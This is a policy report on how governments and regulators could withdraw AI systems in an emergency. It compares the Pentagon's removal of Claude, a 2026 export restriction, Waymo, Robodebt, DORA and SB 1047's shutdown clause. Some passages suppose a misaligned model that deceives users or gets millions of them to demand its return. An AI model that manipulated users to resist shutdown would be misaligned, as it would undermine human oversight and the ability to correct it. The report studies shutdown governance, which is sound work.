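Businesses have also opposed rules that would mainly bind their suppliers. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which Governor Newsom later vetoed. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which hardly any start-up could afford. Even so, founders of more than 140 start-ups signed a letter, organised by the start-up investor Y Combinator, opposing an early version. Many start-ups build on open models, which anyone can download and adapt, and the founders feared that developers would stop releasing these if the law made them liable for misuse. Switching vendors would not have helped, because the bill covered every developer of very large models that did business in the state.

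The legislature narrowed the bill and clarified that developers did not have to be able to shut down copies outside their control. Newsom still vetoed it, arguing that it singled out the largest models whether or not people used them for anything risky. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democrats in Congress had also opposed the bill, so nobody can tell how much the start-ups' opposition contributed to the veto, but it did let opponents present the bill as a threat to small companies.

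In Europe, large companies that use AI have also lobbied to delay its regulation. The EU's AI Act was due to impose duties on general-purpose models in August 2025 and on many high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, a year later. In July 2025 the heads of 46 companies and associations asked for a two-year pause. Until then, the lobbying had come mainly from American technology companies, according to heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*. The signatories included the supermarket chain Carrefour, the airline Lufthansa and the bank BNP Paribas (RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act*).

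The European Commission at first refused a general pause, as Agence Europe reported in *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*, and the duties on general-purpose models took effect on time. But in November the Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk systems, and the delay became law in July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* lists the new dates as December 2027 for standalone systems (a 16-month delay) and August 2028 for those inside products (12 months).

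The companies got much of what they wanted on high-risk systems, though perhaps not because they asked. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Poland and the Czech Republic had already sought a delay. The official reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. The campaign took a year to postpone rules that had not yet taken effect, far longer than an emergency would allow.

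### Users who wanted their model back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Some users had come to treat the older model as a friend. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a post from one user who wrote that the model had helped them through depression. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said that newer models now offered a warmer style and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, though this could still mean hundreds of thousands of people. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) accused the company of a "calculated breach of trust", but OpenAI went ahead. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*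 (2026) reports that some users tried to build their own versions.

OpenAI succeeded the second time partly because it had improved the substitutes and waited for most people to switch. In an emergency there would be no time to wait, so the withdrawal would look more like August 2025. A government might resist users' demands for longer than OpenAI did, since it wouldn't lose subscriptions. But users' attachment could be part of the danger, because a misaligned model that talked to millions of people every day might encourage them to demand its return.

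In March 2024, at TikTok's urging, its users flooded congressional offices with calls opposing a bill to ban the app unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. A House committee approved the bill 50–0 the same day. It became law in April, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in January 2025. TikTok then went offline in the United States for about half a day and returned when Trump, who was about to take office, promised not to enforce the law yet. Over the next year, he repeatedly postponed enforcement, although the law allowed only one 90-day extension. In January 2026, ByteDance handed control of the American business to a group of investors.

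TikTok's users lost in Congress and in court, but the app stayed on because one official wouldn't enforce the law. The number of users probably mattered to Trump, who credited TikTok with helping him win young voters, though a major Republican donor also had a large stake in ByteDance. The ban failed even though Instagram and YouTube offered similar videos. A TikTok creator who switches apps leaves an audience behind, whereas the claims company can change models without anyone else having to move. Most AI customers should therefore be easier to move than TikTok's users. Exceptions include people attached to a chatbot and the military users and contractors who preferred Claude.

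### Who would welcome a withdrawal

Workers are the most obvious opponents of an employer that wants its AI back. Hollywood writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. The actors' union later urged Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047, California's AI safety bill. But most workers don't yet see AI as a threat to jobs at their own firm. Yotzov and colleagues found that employees expected AI to raise employment at their firm by 0.5 percent over three years, while executives expected it to cut employment by 0.7 percent. Workers who use AI at work might even side with the employer.

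Rival vendors gain customers if a government withdraws one company's model. *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’* (Birchall, 2026) reports that the head of UpCloud, a Finnish cloud company, said after the June suspension that customers were taking their dependence on American technology more seriously. Other rivals may worry that their own models will be withdrawn next. Executives from Google, which competes with Anthropic but also owns part of it, were among those who signed the letter against the June order.

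Firms harmed by AI have sometimes asked for its withdrawal. When The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright in 2023, it asked the court to order the destruction of models trained on its articles. Such disputes tend to end in payment. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion for downloading pirated books and to destroy its copies, but it kept its models. Banks under attack from a dangerous model would push harder for its withdrawal, because they could not wait years for compensation.

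## What happened when governments ordered AI systems withdrawn

The US government ordered two withdrawals of Anthropic's Claude models in 2026. The Pentagon took about seven months to stop using Claude, but when the government restricted two new Claude models in June, every customer lost access to them almost at once. This difference in speed is some of the best evidence so far on what makes a withdrawal slow.

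### Why the Pentagon dropped Claude

Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks in late 2024. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that it was the only large language model publicly known to run there until early 2026. Claude became part of Maven, a platform built with the software company Palantir that combines intelligence from many sensors into one picture for troops. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Claude was deeply integrated there by the time of the dispute. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an independent agent. It summarised information and had no connection to weapons.

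Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes how a dispute over contract terms led the Defense Department to order Claude's removal. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic's terms ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and on 26 February the company refused to drop those limits. The next day Hegseth announced that he would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth made the formal decision on 3 March. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Claude as soon as practical and within 180 days.

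The Pentagon's dependence on Claude was part of the reason for removing it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, wrote in a memo that Anthropic could alter the model's weights and safeguards. He also doubted that the company would keep its software working, because an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote kill switch. The Pentagon decided that it relied too much on a supplier it couldn't control, whereas people who expect dependence to protect AI assume that heavy users will want to keep what they have. Its concern was a reason to change vendors, and it never considered giving up AI.

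The department claimed that withdrawing Claude was urgent but allowed six months for it. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after Hegseth's announcement, and the military used Claude in that campaign. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei called it a priority that troops not lose important tools during major combat. The government would hardly have used Claude in a war if it thought the model might fail soldiers at any moment, so officials seem to have worried more about what Anthropic might do later.

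### Users who delayed

Companies that sell to the Pentagon found Anthropic's Claude useful, but moved quickly to remove it to keep the Pentagon as a customer. An investor in defence technology told Capital Brief that most of the firm's portfolio companies had large military contracts and so interpreted the requirements very strictly. Lockheed Martin was also expected to remove Anthropic's technology.

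The Pentagon's own staff were more reluctant. In March, Reuters journalists writing in Air Force Times found that some users were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building automated tasks with Claude, while others were preparing to return to it once the dispute ended. A chief information officer at one federal agency planned to delay, betting on a settlement before the deadline. An IT contractor said that career staff hated the order because they had only just got military users comfortable with AI. One official said that people were complying anyway because "no one wants to end their career over this".

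Estimates of how long the replacement would take depended on which tasks they included. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple. But Palantir had built many of Maven's prompts and workflows with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and would have to rebuild parts of the software. Any replacement also needed security approval. One contractor told Reuters that recertifying the affected systems could take months. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, said certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaced an existing one.

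Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand with tools such as Excel. This was slower, but it gave part of the Pentagon's work a fallback that didn't use AI. Kahn saw a danger that people who had learned to spot Claude's typical mistakes would keep checking for those after switching to a new model that made different ones.

### Ninety percent by September

On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other vendors and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The department had already missed its own 180-day deadline, which passed on 2 September. On 5 October a Pentagon official said the department had stopped using Anthropic's products.

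Former defence officials and contractors gave the BBC a different account of the final months. Genbeta's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), which relays the BBC's reporting, says the military used Claude until late September for research, analysis, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran. It also says Claude was still in Maven more than a month after Hegseth's deadline. If so, Michael was wrong about Maven, the most important system.

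Both accounts could be partly true if Palantir had moved the main platform while some units kept older workflows, but that is a guess. Michael had an obvious interest in making the move look smooth. Most of the BBC's sources were anonymous, and some may have wanted Claude back. The disagreement is mostly embarrassing in a contract dispute, but if the model had been misaligned, a few forgotten workflows still using it could have mattered more than the 90 percent that had moved.

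Seven months is still roughly half of Saunders's estimate. His figure may have been right for ordinary procedures, since the department rushed this migration. The department also had other willing suppliers. OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, and Elon Musk's xAI supplied its Grok models.

The Pentagon's losses are harder to judge. Michael claimed that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than either, but a contractor had complained in March that Grok gave inconsistent answers. Another official told Vincent that Claude, on a home computer, did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to restrictions on the government systems, where staff couldn't build AI agents or connect the model to their email, so the comparison is little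 evidence of how good Claude itself is.

Michael now says relying on a single model was a mistake, and the Pentagon uses several. Dropping one vendor should therefore be easier next time, whereas the dependence view would predict that a withdrawal of this scale becomes harder. Withdrawing every vendor's models may be getting harder, however. One official has told staff not to bring in any work they haven't run through AI at least once.

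### What the courts allowed

Anthropic sued on 9 March, and two courts reached different results because the Pentagon had used two different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation made under the narrower law. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor but barred it from telling contractors to end unrelated business with Anthropic as punishment for refusing the Pentagon's terms.

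The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority thought Anthropic's good intentions didn't matter under the relevant law, a 2018 act on the security of government purchases. For them, it was enough that the company shaped how Claude behaved and could prevent it from doing what the military wanted. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that restricted models might shut down during an operation, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

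Two parts of the ruling could help a government faced with a dangerous model in an emergency. The judges accepted that the Pentagon could exclude Claude first and hear Anthropic's objections afterwards, because it needed to move quickly. They also accepted that it could cut ties with the company completely without examining how each contractor used the model. But the act covers only what the government and its contractors put in government systems, so it would not let anyone switch off a model at a private hospital.

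The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought Congress had meant the law for deliberate sabotage, not for a company that openly enforced limits on its product. In October, 17 former senior officials from both parties' administrations asked the full court to rehear the case. They called the security label a pretext and said the ruling would threaten every defence contractor (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

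If the former officials are right about the motive, the case may make a real emergency harder to handle. After a government has called one company a security risk during an argument over contract terms, the next company can more easily claim that such a warning is a pretext, even when the risk is genuine.

None of this opposition stopped the removal. The administration itself was divided. In early September, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, according to *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026). Those who supported keeping Claude included its users, its maker, many former officials and a federal judge who ruled for Anthropic on one of the two laws, but they delayed its removal by perhaps a month.

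### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, and on 12 June the government restricted them with an export-control order over national security concerns. In April, Anthropic had kept an earlier model of the same class from general release because it was so capable at hacking. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so under the order every customer lost access to the models.

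No other case comes as close to an emergency reversal, and the coalition behind AI did not prevent it. Anthropic could cut off access centrally, without waiting for customers to remove anything. The models were three days old, so nobody had built much around them. The government had also found a power it could use immediately, although it was partly luck that this power suited a withdrawal. If Anthropic had known its users' nationalities, it could have obeyed the order and kept serving every American.

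The executives who signed the letter against the order wanted to use the models to find flaws in software. They had a point, since withdrawing such a model takes a tool away from defenders as well as attackers. Their argument would not apply to a model that might work against its users.

Access began to return on 1 July, 19 days after the order. The executives wanted the models back and Anthropic was losing sales, so the people pressing for a quick return had much clearer interests than anyone who might have wanted more time. Barrett and colleagues expect a stop to end too early at this stage. Whether this one did depends on how serious the risk was, which the executives and the government disagreed about, and on how well Anthropic had dealt with it.

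### Waymo's cars leave the freeway

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a closed freeway construction zone and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

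Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries. Its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Even if that figure is right, it averages all kinds of driving, and California was worried about how the cars behaved at roadworks. The company could accept the restriction without losing much business because its cars kept working on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that one of the two faults for which Waymo recalled cars that month had no fix yet.

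California has also withdrawn an entire driverless car service. On 2 October 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it believed the company had withheld video of the accident. Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide two days later, and General Motors abandoned the business the following year.

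Both cases support the view that rules made in advance matter most. Driverless cars need a state permit, so California already had a law it could use. The regulator can suspend the permit, the company can recall its cars from a control centre, and passengers can take a taxi. No government requires a comparable permit for a general-purpose chatbot. A car that drives past a police cordon is also much easier to judge than a model that may be pursuing the wrong goal.

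### Systems that public bodies cancelled

Governments were cancelling automated systems well before ChatGPT. In *Automating Public Services* (2022), the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University examined 61 systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. Agencies used them for work such as detecting welfare fraud, predicting crime and identifying children at risk. Some agencies cancelled systems because they did not work well enough to keep. Others acted after court cases, press investigations or protests.

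The study shows that public bodies can give up systems they have paid for, and that scattered groups of people can make them do it. But the researchers chose to study cancellations, so their cases can't show how often agencies kept harmful systems. Perez's incidents help correct for this, because in most of them nobody stopped the system. Many of the 61 cancelled systems were also used by a single agency that still had caseworkers to do the job.

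Two well-known cases from that period show how much the speed of withdrawal can vary. In August 2020, with exams cancelled because of the pandemic, England's exam regulator used a statistical formula to set grades. The formula lowered about two-fifths of the grades teachers had estimated for school leavers. Students protested, and ministers at first refused to change course, but the government abandoned the formula four days after publishing the results. It could replace every grade immediately because the teachers' estimates were already on file.

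Australia took about four years to stop Robodebt, which calculated welfare debts by averaging people's yearly income across fortnights and billed many people for money they did not owe. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method might be unlawful. The government expected large savings from it and kept using it until November 2019, when it was about to lose in court. It later agreed to refund hundreds of thousands of people. Caseworkers could have gone back to checking payslips, but that would have cost money and recovered fewer debts. The people affected were also mostly poor and dealt with the agency one at a time, whereas the English students all got their results on the same morning.

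### How the cases compare

| Case | Time in use | Substitutes | Time to stop | Who resisted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | More than a year | Rival models and some manual work | About seven months | Staff, some contractors, Anthropic, former officials | Out of use, with a rehearing sought |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Three days | Anthropic's older models and rival models | Almost immediate | More than a hundred executives | Access began to return after 19 days |
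| Waymo on California freeways, 2026 | About a year | City streets and human drivers | Immediate in California, with a wider pause within a week | Waymo defended its record but widened the pause | City rides continued |
| England's exam formula, 2020 | One set of results | Teachers' estimates | Four days | Ministers, briefly | Abandoned |
| Robodebt, 2015–2019 | About four years | Checks by caseworkers | About five years from the first legal warning | Ministers and officials | Ended, with refunds |

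The two slowest withdrawals involved systems that had been in use for a long time, which fits the dependence view. But Waymo stopped its freeway rides within days, after offering them for about a year. Waymo could recall every car itself, while the Pentagon had to find and rebuild work scattered across many offices. A government preparing for an emergency might therefore benefit more from a central off switch and a list of where each model runs than from limiting how long people use it.

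Each of the 2026 orders applied to one supplier, and alternatives were available each time. The Pentagon could turn to OpenAI and xAI, which supports Sacks's argument about replacing a failed company but doesn't show what happens when there is no replacement. An order against all general-purpose models would have left Maven's users with the spreadsheets that some of them went back to in March, in the middle of a war.

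The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's terms, and the June order concerned what people might do with the models. Neither order came from a finding that Claude was misaligned. The staff who delayed thought they were being made to give up a good tool for a bad reason. If a credible expert had told them that Claude was deceiving them, they might have stopped using it the same afternoon, or they might not have believed the expert after more than a year of getting useful answers from it.

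## Does critical-infrastructure status shield AI providers or bind them?

Governments give a special legal status to services whose failure would cause widespread damage, such as power grids and payment systems. AI developers may soon get a version of it. On 2 December 2026, officials at a conference in Paris said that AI developers would probably qualify for direct supervision by European financial regulators, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). This status might shield a developer, because a government may never dare to stop a service it has called critical. It might also bind the developer by giving officials what they need for an orderly withdrawal: inspection rights, records of who depends on the developer, and legal powers.

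### What a provider owes and what it gets

The duties mostly aim to keep a service running. Cloud companies that supply British banks must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Verdict. The PRA Rulebook, which contains the Bank of England's rules for banks and their main suppliers, describes exercises in which a provider simulates a severe but plausible incident to test how well it handles a breakdown. A regulator worried about a dangerous model would also want the provider's customers to practise working without that model.

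The help that providers get in return varies more. In September 2024 the UK made data centres part of its critical national infrastructure, alongside power and water. The government set up a team to watch for threats to them and promised priority access to the security agencies. Its November 2025 cyber security bill also proposed requiring large data centres to report serious incidents. This status protects the building and its computers whatever they are running, so a government could help a data centre through a flood and still order it to switch off a model.

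The United States has relied more on cooperation. A 2013 presidential directive sorted critical infrastructure into sixteen sectors, including information technology, communications and finance. A 2024 memorandum kept the same list, which has no separate sector for AI. Companies in these sectors mainly receive warnings and advice, and any binding duties come from other laws. A separate 2013 order required the Department of Homeland Security to identify individual companies where a cyberattack could be catastrophic, but it excluded commercial IT products and consumer IT services, which would probably include chatbots. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 proposed a centre for sharing warnings about AI security threats with critical industries, which treats AI more as a risk to infrastructure than as infrastructure.

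### Clouds are on the lists, but AI developers are not

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep registers of their technology contracts. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how regulators used these registers to identify the suppliers that the industry relied on most and could least easily replace. In November 2025 they designated 19 companies as critical. The list includes cloud, data-centre, network and financial technology firms, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025). Amazon, Google and Microsoft are on it for their cloud services, but OpenAI and Anthropic are not, and the regulators gave no date for adding them.

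Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties". The first four, designated from 13 July 2026, are the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. According to the Treasury's announcement, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, oversight applies only to their services to the financial sector. A parliamentary committee had recommended that the Treasury designate AI providers too (Financial Institutions News, *Government announces first critical third party designations*, 2026).

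Amazon, Microsoft and Google also sell access to AI models through their clouds, so many banks already get a model from a company on both lists. But a regulator that inspects Amazon's cloud will learn much more about its backup systems than about whether Claude is misaligned.

The EU's AI Act is the main exception, because it designates models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of such models must assess the risks and report serious incidents. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power in August 2026 to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine one that refuses up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue. Designation under DORA depends on the harm that losing a service would cause, while the AI Act is concerned with the harm a model could do if it stays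 in use. A widely used and dangerous model would qualify under both, and the officials enforcing DORA might want to keep it running while those enforcing the AI Act want it withdrawn.

### How regulators could make banks leave a provider

DORA lets regulators order financial firms to stop using a designated provider, but the process is slow. Suppose OpenAI were designated and its European overseer decided that one of its models was unsafe for banks. Under the official text on EUR-Lex, the overseer would plan recommendations and give OpenAI 30 days to explain how they would affect customers outside finance. Once the overseer issued the recommendations, OpenAI would have 60 days to accept them or explain why it wouldn't. National regulators would tell banks about the risk. If a bank then did too little about it, its regulator could warn the bank and decide within another 60 days whether to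 make it suspend the service.

These periods add up to 150 days, or fewer if everyone answers early. The regulator must then give the bank time to carry out its exit plan. This timetable might suit a withdrawal like the Pentagon's, which took about seven months, but not an emergency reversal. A regulator might act faster by finding that the bank's own use of the model broke DORA's rules, because it can order a bank to stop any practice that breaks them.

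DORA puts more pressure on the banks than on the provider. The overseer can't fine a provider for rejecting a recommendation, but it can fine one for withholding information or refusing an inspection. The fine is up to 1 percent of the provider's average daily revenue for each day, for at most six months. If a company's revenue the year before was $81 billion, which was Anthropic's annual run rate in October, it would pay at most about $400 million.

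The overseer's reach outside Europe is also limited. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) warned of this in the case of cloud providers in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*. The overseer can inspect a site in California only if the company consents and the US government doesn't object. However, European financial firms may not use a designated foreign provider unless it sets up an EU subsidiary within a year. A developer that refused would lose those customers.

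The exit plans could also cause problems. For their most important functions, banks must have contracts that oblige the old provider to keep the service going while they move to another. This is sensible if the old provider has become expensive or unreliable, but it would keep a misaligned model running for weeks when it should be off. A legal order would presumably override the contract, but the bank might have no plan for leaving the provider overnight.

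British regulators could move much faster. The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, as amended in 2023, lets them direct a critical third party to do anything or stop doing anything, with immediate effect if necessary. If the direction is meant to reduce a threat to the financial system, nobody can sue the company for damages for obeying it, which would help an AI developer worried about breaking its contracts. The regulators could not give Anthropic such a direction today, because it isn't designated as a critical third party, but they could presumably tell Amazon to stop supplying banks with a particular model.

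The same Act also lets regulators ban financial firms from using a provider, but its conditions make this power nearly unusable. The provider must have broken a rule, and the regulator must be satisfied that the ban "will not threaten the stability of, or confidence in" the financial system. The Treasury can designate a company only if disruption to its services could threaten that same stability or confidence, so the more banks depend on a provider, the harder it is to ban it lawfully. A regulator could still ban one service, such as a single model that banks could easily replace, or wait to ban the provider until most banks had stopped using it.

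| Regime | What it covers now | Power to end the use of a service | Main weakness in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA (EU) | 19 technology companies, including cloud and data-centre firms | Regulators can order financial firms to suspend or leave it | Months of notice periods |
| Critical third parties (UK) | Four cloud companies' services to finance | Regulators can direct the provider to stop, or ban firms from using it | No AI developer is on the list, and a ban must not threaten stability |
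| Critical national infrastructure (UK) | Data centres | None from the status itself | Protects the building, whatever runs in it |
| Critical infrastructure sectors (US) | Whole industries, such as information technology | None from the status itself | Mostly voluntary |
| AI Act (EU) | General-purpose models with systemic risk | The Commission can ask the developer to withdraw the model | A developer that refuses may only face a fine |

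None of the financial regulators' powers would stop a hospital from using a model. DORA also requires the overseer to minimise disruption to customers outside finance, which is a reason for caution about any measure that would force a provider to switch off a model for everyone.

### Whether officials stop what they have called critical

The pandemic offers some evidence that critical status works as a shield. In March 2020 the US cybersecurity agency published a list of essential workers, based on the sixteen sectors, to help states decide who should still go to work during lockdowns. The list included data-centre staff. California's stay-at-home order exempted the critical sectors as a whole. Gun makers and gun shops were not on the first list, but they lobbied to be added and appeared in a new version nine days later. The list was only advice, but every industry on it could cite it as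 a reason to stay open.

An order to withdraw all general-purpose models would probably produce a similar list of exemptions. The hospitals, banks and power companies on it might be where a misaligned model could do the most harm.

Critical status did not delay the closure of American airspace on 11 September 2001. The US government had counted aviation as critical infrastructure since 1998, but it still ordered about 4,500 aircraft to land, and almost all civilian flights were on the ground within three hours. Airlines began flying again two days later. The Federal Aviation Administration already had the power to close the airspace, and people had seen the danger on television. The danger from a misaligned model would be much less obvious, so officials might give more weight to the people who called the model critical.

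Some AI companies seem to want the status. Marc Andries, who helps to direct DORA's oversight, said in Paris that AI companies had expressed interest in joining, Business Quarter reports. DORA lets an unlisted provider apply, and the authorities must answer within six months. Designated providers must accept inspections and pay for them, but the status would also help an AI company sell to banks, since RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* tells financial firms they can take some reassurance from a supplier's designation. National regulators also need the overseer's agreement before they take measures concerning a designated provider, so a company might prefer one European supervisor to more than two dozen national ones. Leicht's point about seeming too big to fail applies here too, since an official finding that the financial system relies on a company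 is more convincing than the company's own claim.

Designation as a critical provider gives a company no permanent legal guarantee. In Britain, designation is not the same as authorisation, and the Treasury can remove a designation, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). Neither DORA nor the British regime includes any provision for rescuing a provider. Any shield would come from what customers and ministers believe about the status, and they may not know what the law says.

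DORA's registers of supplier contracts are the best argument that designation binds AI providers. If DORA's overseers designated an AI developer, they would already have lists of the financial firms with contracts for its models, including many that buy them through another supplier. Nobody has a comparable list for hospitals or power companies, so officials would have to search for the models office by office, as the Pentagon did for Claude.

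### Fifteen hours without part of Amazon's cloud

Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, two automated programs at Amazon Web Services interfered with each other and deleted the internet address of a database service in Virginia. Engineers restored the address in under three hours, but by then the failure had spread to the systems that start new servers, and Amazon took almost fifteen hours in all to restore normal service. The outage disrupted thousands of companies worldwide. In Britain, customers of Lloyds and Halifax had trouble reaching their accounts, and the tax authority's website had problems. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* cites the outage as a sign of how much British finance depends on a few suppliers.

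CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, estimated the insured losses at between $38 million and $581 million. Total losses were certainly higher, because many businesses have no such insurance and many policies start paying only after a service has been down for several hours. Smaller failures of this kind are common. DORA's first annual report traced a third of financial firms' technology failures to outside suppliers (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*).

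The outage is an imperfect guide to what withdrawing a model would cost. Amazon's customers lost databases and log-in systems as well as computing. A bank that lost only its AI model could still look up a balance, so for most customers an hour without a model should cost less than an hour without the cloud. But an emergency withdrawal might last three weeks, about 35 times as long as the outage. Losses wouldn't grow in proportion, because some customers would find substitutes after the first few days, while backlogs would keep growing for those who couldn't.

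Amazon's customers also had no warning, but a planned withdrawal could come with some. Even a few hours' notice would have let some of the banks switch to backups in another region.

### The shutdown clause in California's vetoed bill

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered both the shutdown of an AI system and the side effects of that shutdown in a single rule. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) describes the bill as an attempt to regulate AI because of its potential existential risk.

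The bill defined a full shutdown as an end to training a covered model and to running every copy and modified version that the developer controlled. It required developers, before they began training, to have the ability to carry out a full shutdown promptly and to write down the conditions under which they would do it. It required companies that ran large computing clusters to have a similar ability to shut down the models of their biggest customers. A cloud company could then have stopped a model if its developer would not.

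The bill also required developers to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. A careful developer might have listed its most important users and kept an older model ready for them, but a reluctant one could have cited the same provision to justify delaying a shutdown. The bill didn't define how much disruption would be too much, or how great a danger would outweigh it.

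The bill also left this judgement to the developer, which would lose revenue from a shutdown. A developer may not know that a power company uses its model if the model came built into another company's software. The state's attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction, but the bill gave no regulator the power to order a shutdown directly.

Laws differ in how they treat the disruption that withdrawing a system can cause. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to deactivate high-risk systems safely, though Druzin and colleagues say it is debatable whether this works in practice. DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, requires the regulator to weigh the disruption to a bank against how serious the risk is before suspending a service. British law goes further and forbids a ban that would destabilise the financial system, however dangerous the service is.

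DORA's approach is the most suitable of these for an emergency, because a shutdown that ignored disruption could kill hospital patients, while one that had to avoid all serious disruption might never happen. But the regulator would need to be able to decide within days, and its decisions would have to cover hospitals and power companies as well as banks.

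## Who knows enough to decide on withdrawal?

An official deciding whether to withdraw a model must weigh its danger against the harm of stopping it, and the company that runs the model has most of the evidence on both. The company has the logs of what the model did, the staff who trained it, and the experience to tell a warning sign from a faulty test. A regulator's dependence on the regulated firm for this kind of knowledge is called information capture. The firm can benefit from it without lying, because officials who hear about a problem only from the firm will probably think about it in the firm's terms.

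An official may know what ought to happen but do something else for a bribe, or in the hope of an industry job that no one has offered. Prosecutors can deal with bribery, and a waiting period before officials may join a company they regulated reduces the second problem. Neither measure helps an honest official who can't check what the company says. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), by the law professor Wendy Wagner, describes a related problem, in which companies send regulators more technical material than the regulators can process. An AI developer could do that just by answering a request for logs in full.

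Honest mistakes can also change the decision. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model is dangerous and would switch it off if that chance were above 15 percent, the threshold in the earlier example of the failing firm. The company truthfully reports that its tests found nothing. If the tests catch 60 percent of dangerous models and never raise a false alarm, the chance falls to about 9 percent and the model stays on. If they catch only 20 percent, the chance is still about 17 percent and the official should switch it off. The company's own staff are best placed to know how good the tests are, and if they overestimate the tests, the official will too.

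### Boeing's engineers checked Boeing's aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner before it carries passengers. The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the checking, because they know the designs and the agency has too few engineers. For the Boeing 737 MAX, it delegated about a third of the certification plans to Boeing at first and nearly nine-tenths by late 2016. Of the Boeing employees who did this work and responded to an internal survey that year, 39 percent said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

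The MAX had new software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. Boeing first designed it to act gently in rare high-speed manoeuvres. During development the company made it much more powerful and extended it to low speeds, where it could act repeatedly on a false reading from one sensor. Important FAA officials did not know how much Boeing had changed it. When Boeing's chief technical pilot asked to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, the FAA agreed.

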